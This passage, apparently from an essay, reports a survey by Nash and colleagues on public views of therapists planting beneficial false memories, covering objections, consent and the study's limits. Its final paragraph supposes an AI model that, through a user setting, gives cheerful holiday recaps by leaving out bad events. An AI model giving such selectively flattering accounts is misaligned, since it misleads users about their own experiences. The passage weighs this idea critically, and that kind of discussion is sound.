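| Reason against | Share | Reason in favour | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful consequences | 37% | The ends justify the means | 36% |
| The ends don't justify the means | 32% | More treatment options | 6% |
| Potential for abuse | 14% | Some people need support | 6% |
| Lack of consent | 10% | It would do no harm | 5% |
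| Doubts that it would work | 8% | No worse than the alternatives | 5% |
| Better alternatives | 7% | | |
| Loss of free will | 3% | | |

People who worried about consequences mentioned psychological harm, damaged trust and the loss of an authentic identity. Some worried that a government might use the method on people who voted for the opposition. A few supporters argued that people misremember things anyway, which is a version of the no-baseline objection.

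Only 10 per cent gave the lack of consent as a reason against the therapy, but 23 per cent said informed consent could make it more acceptable, and 16 per cent wanted professional oversight. When Nash and colleagues asked about a therapist who never revealed the truth, 23 per cent considered this worse and 7 per cent better, some because learning the truth might undo the benefit. Twenty-eight per cent found it less acceptable for parents or teachers to plant the memories than for a therapist to do so, and 4 per cent found it more acceptable.

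The survey can't show how people would react to a real treatment. It may also make the idea look more acceptable than it would be in practice, because in the story the therapy had already worked and the therapist had confessed. The story also combined two things people might object to, the false memory and the deception. Nash and colleagues suggest repeating the survey with a story in which the patient gives full consent. They point out that some patients have improved on placebos they knew were placebos, so a useful false memory might not require deception either.

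Some participants suggested a compromise in which patients agree in advance to deceptive treatment without knowing what form it will take. An AI assistant could offer a similar option, such as a setting that makes holiday recaps cheerful by leaving out the bad parts. A user who turned it on would have consented, which would largely satisfy the process view. But a year later they might have forgotten both the setting and the ferry, and on the informed-preference view the assistant should still mention the ferry before booking the same trip again.
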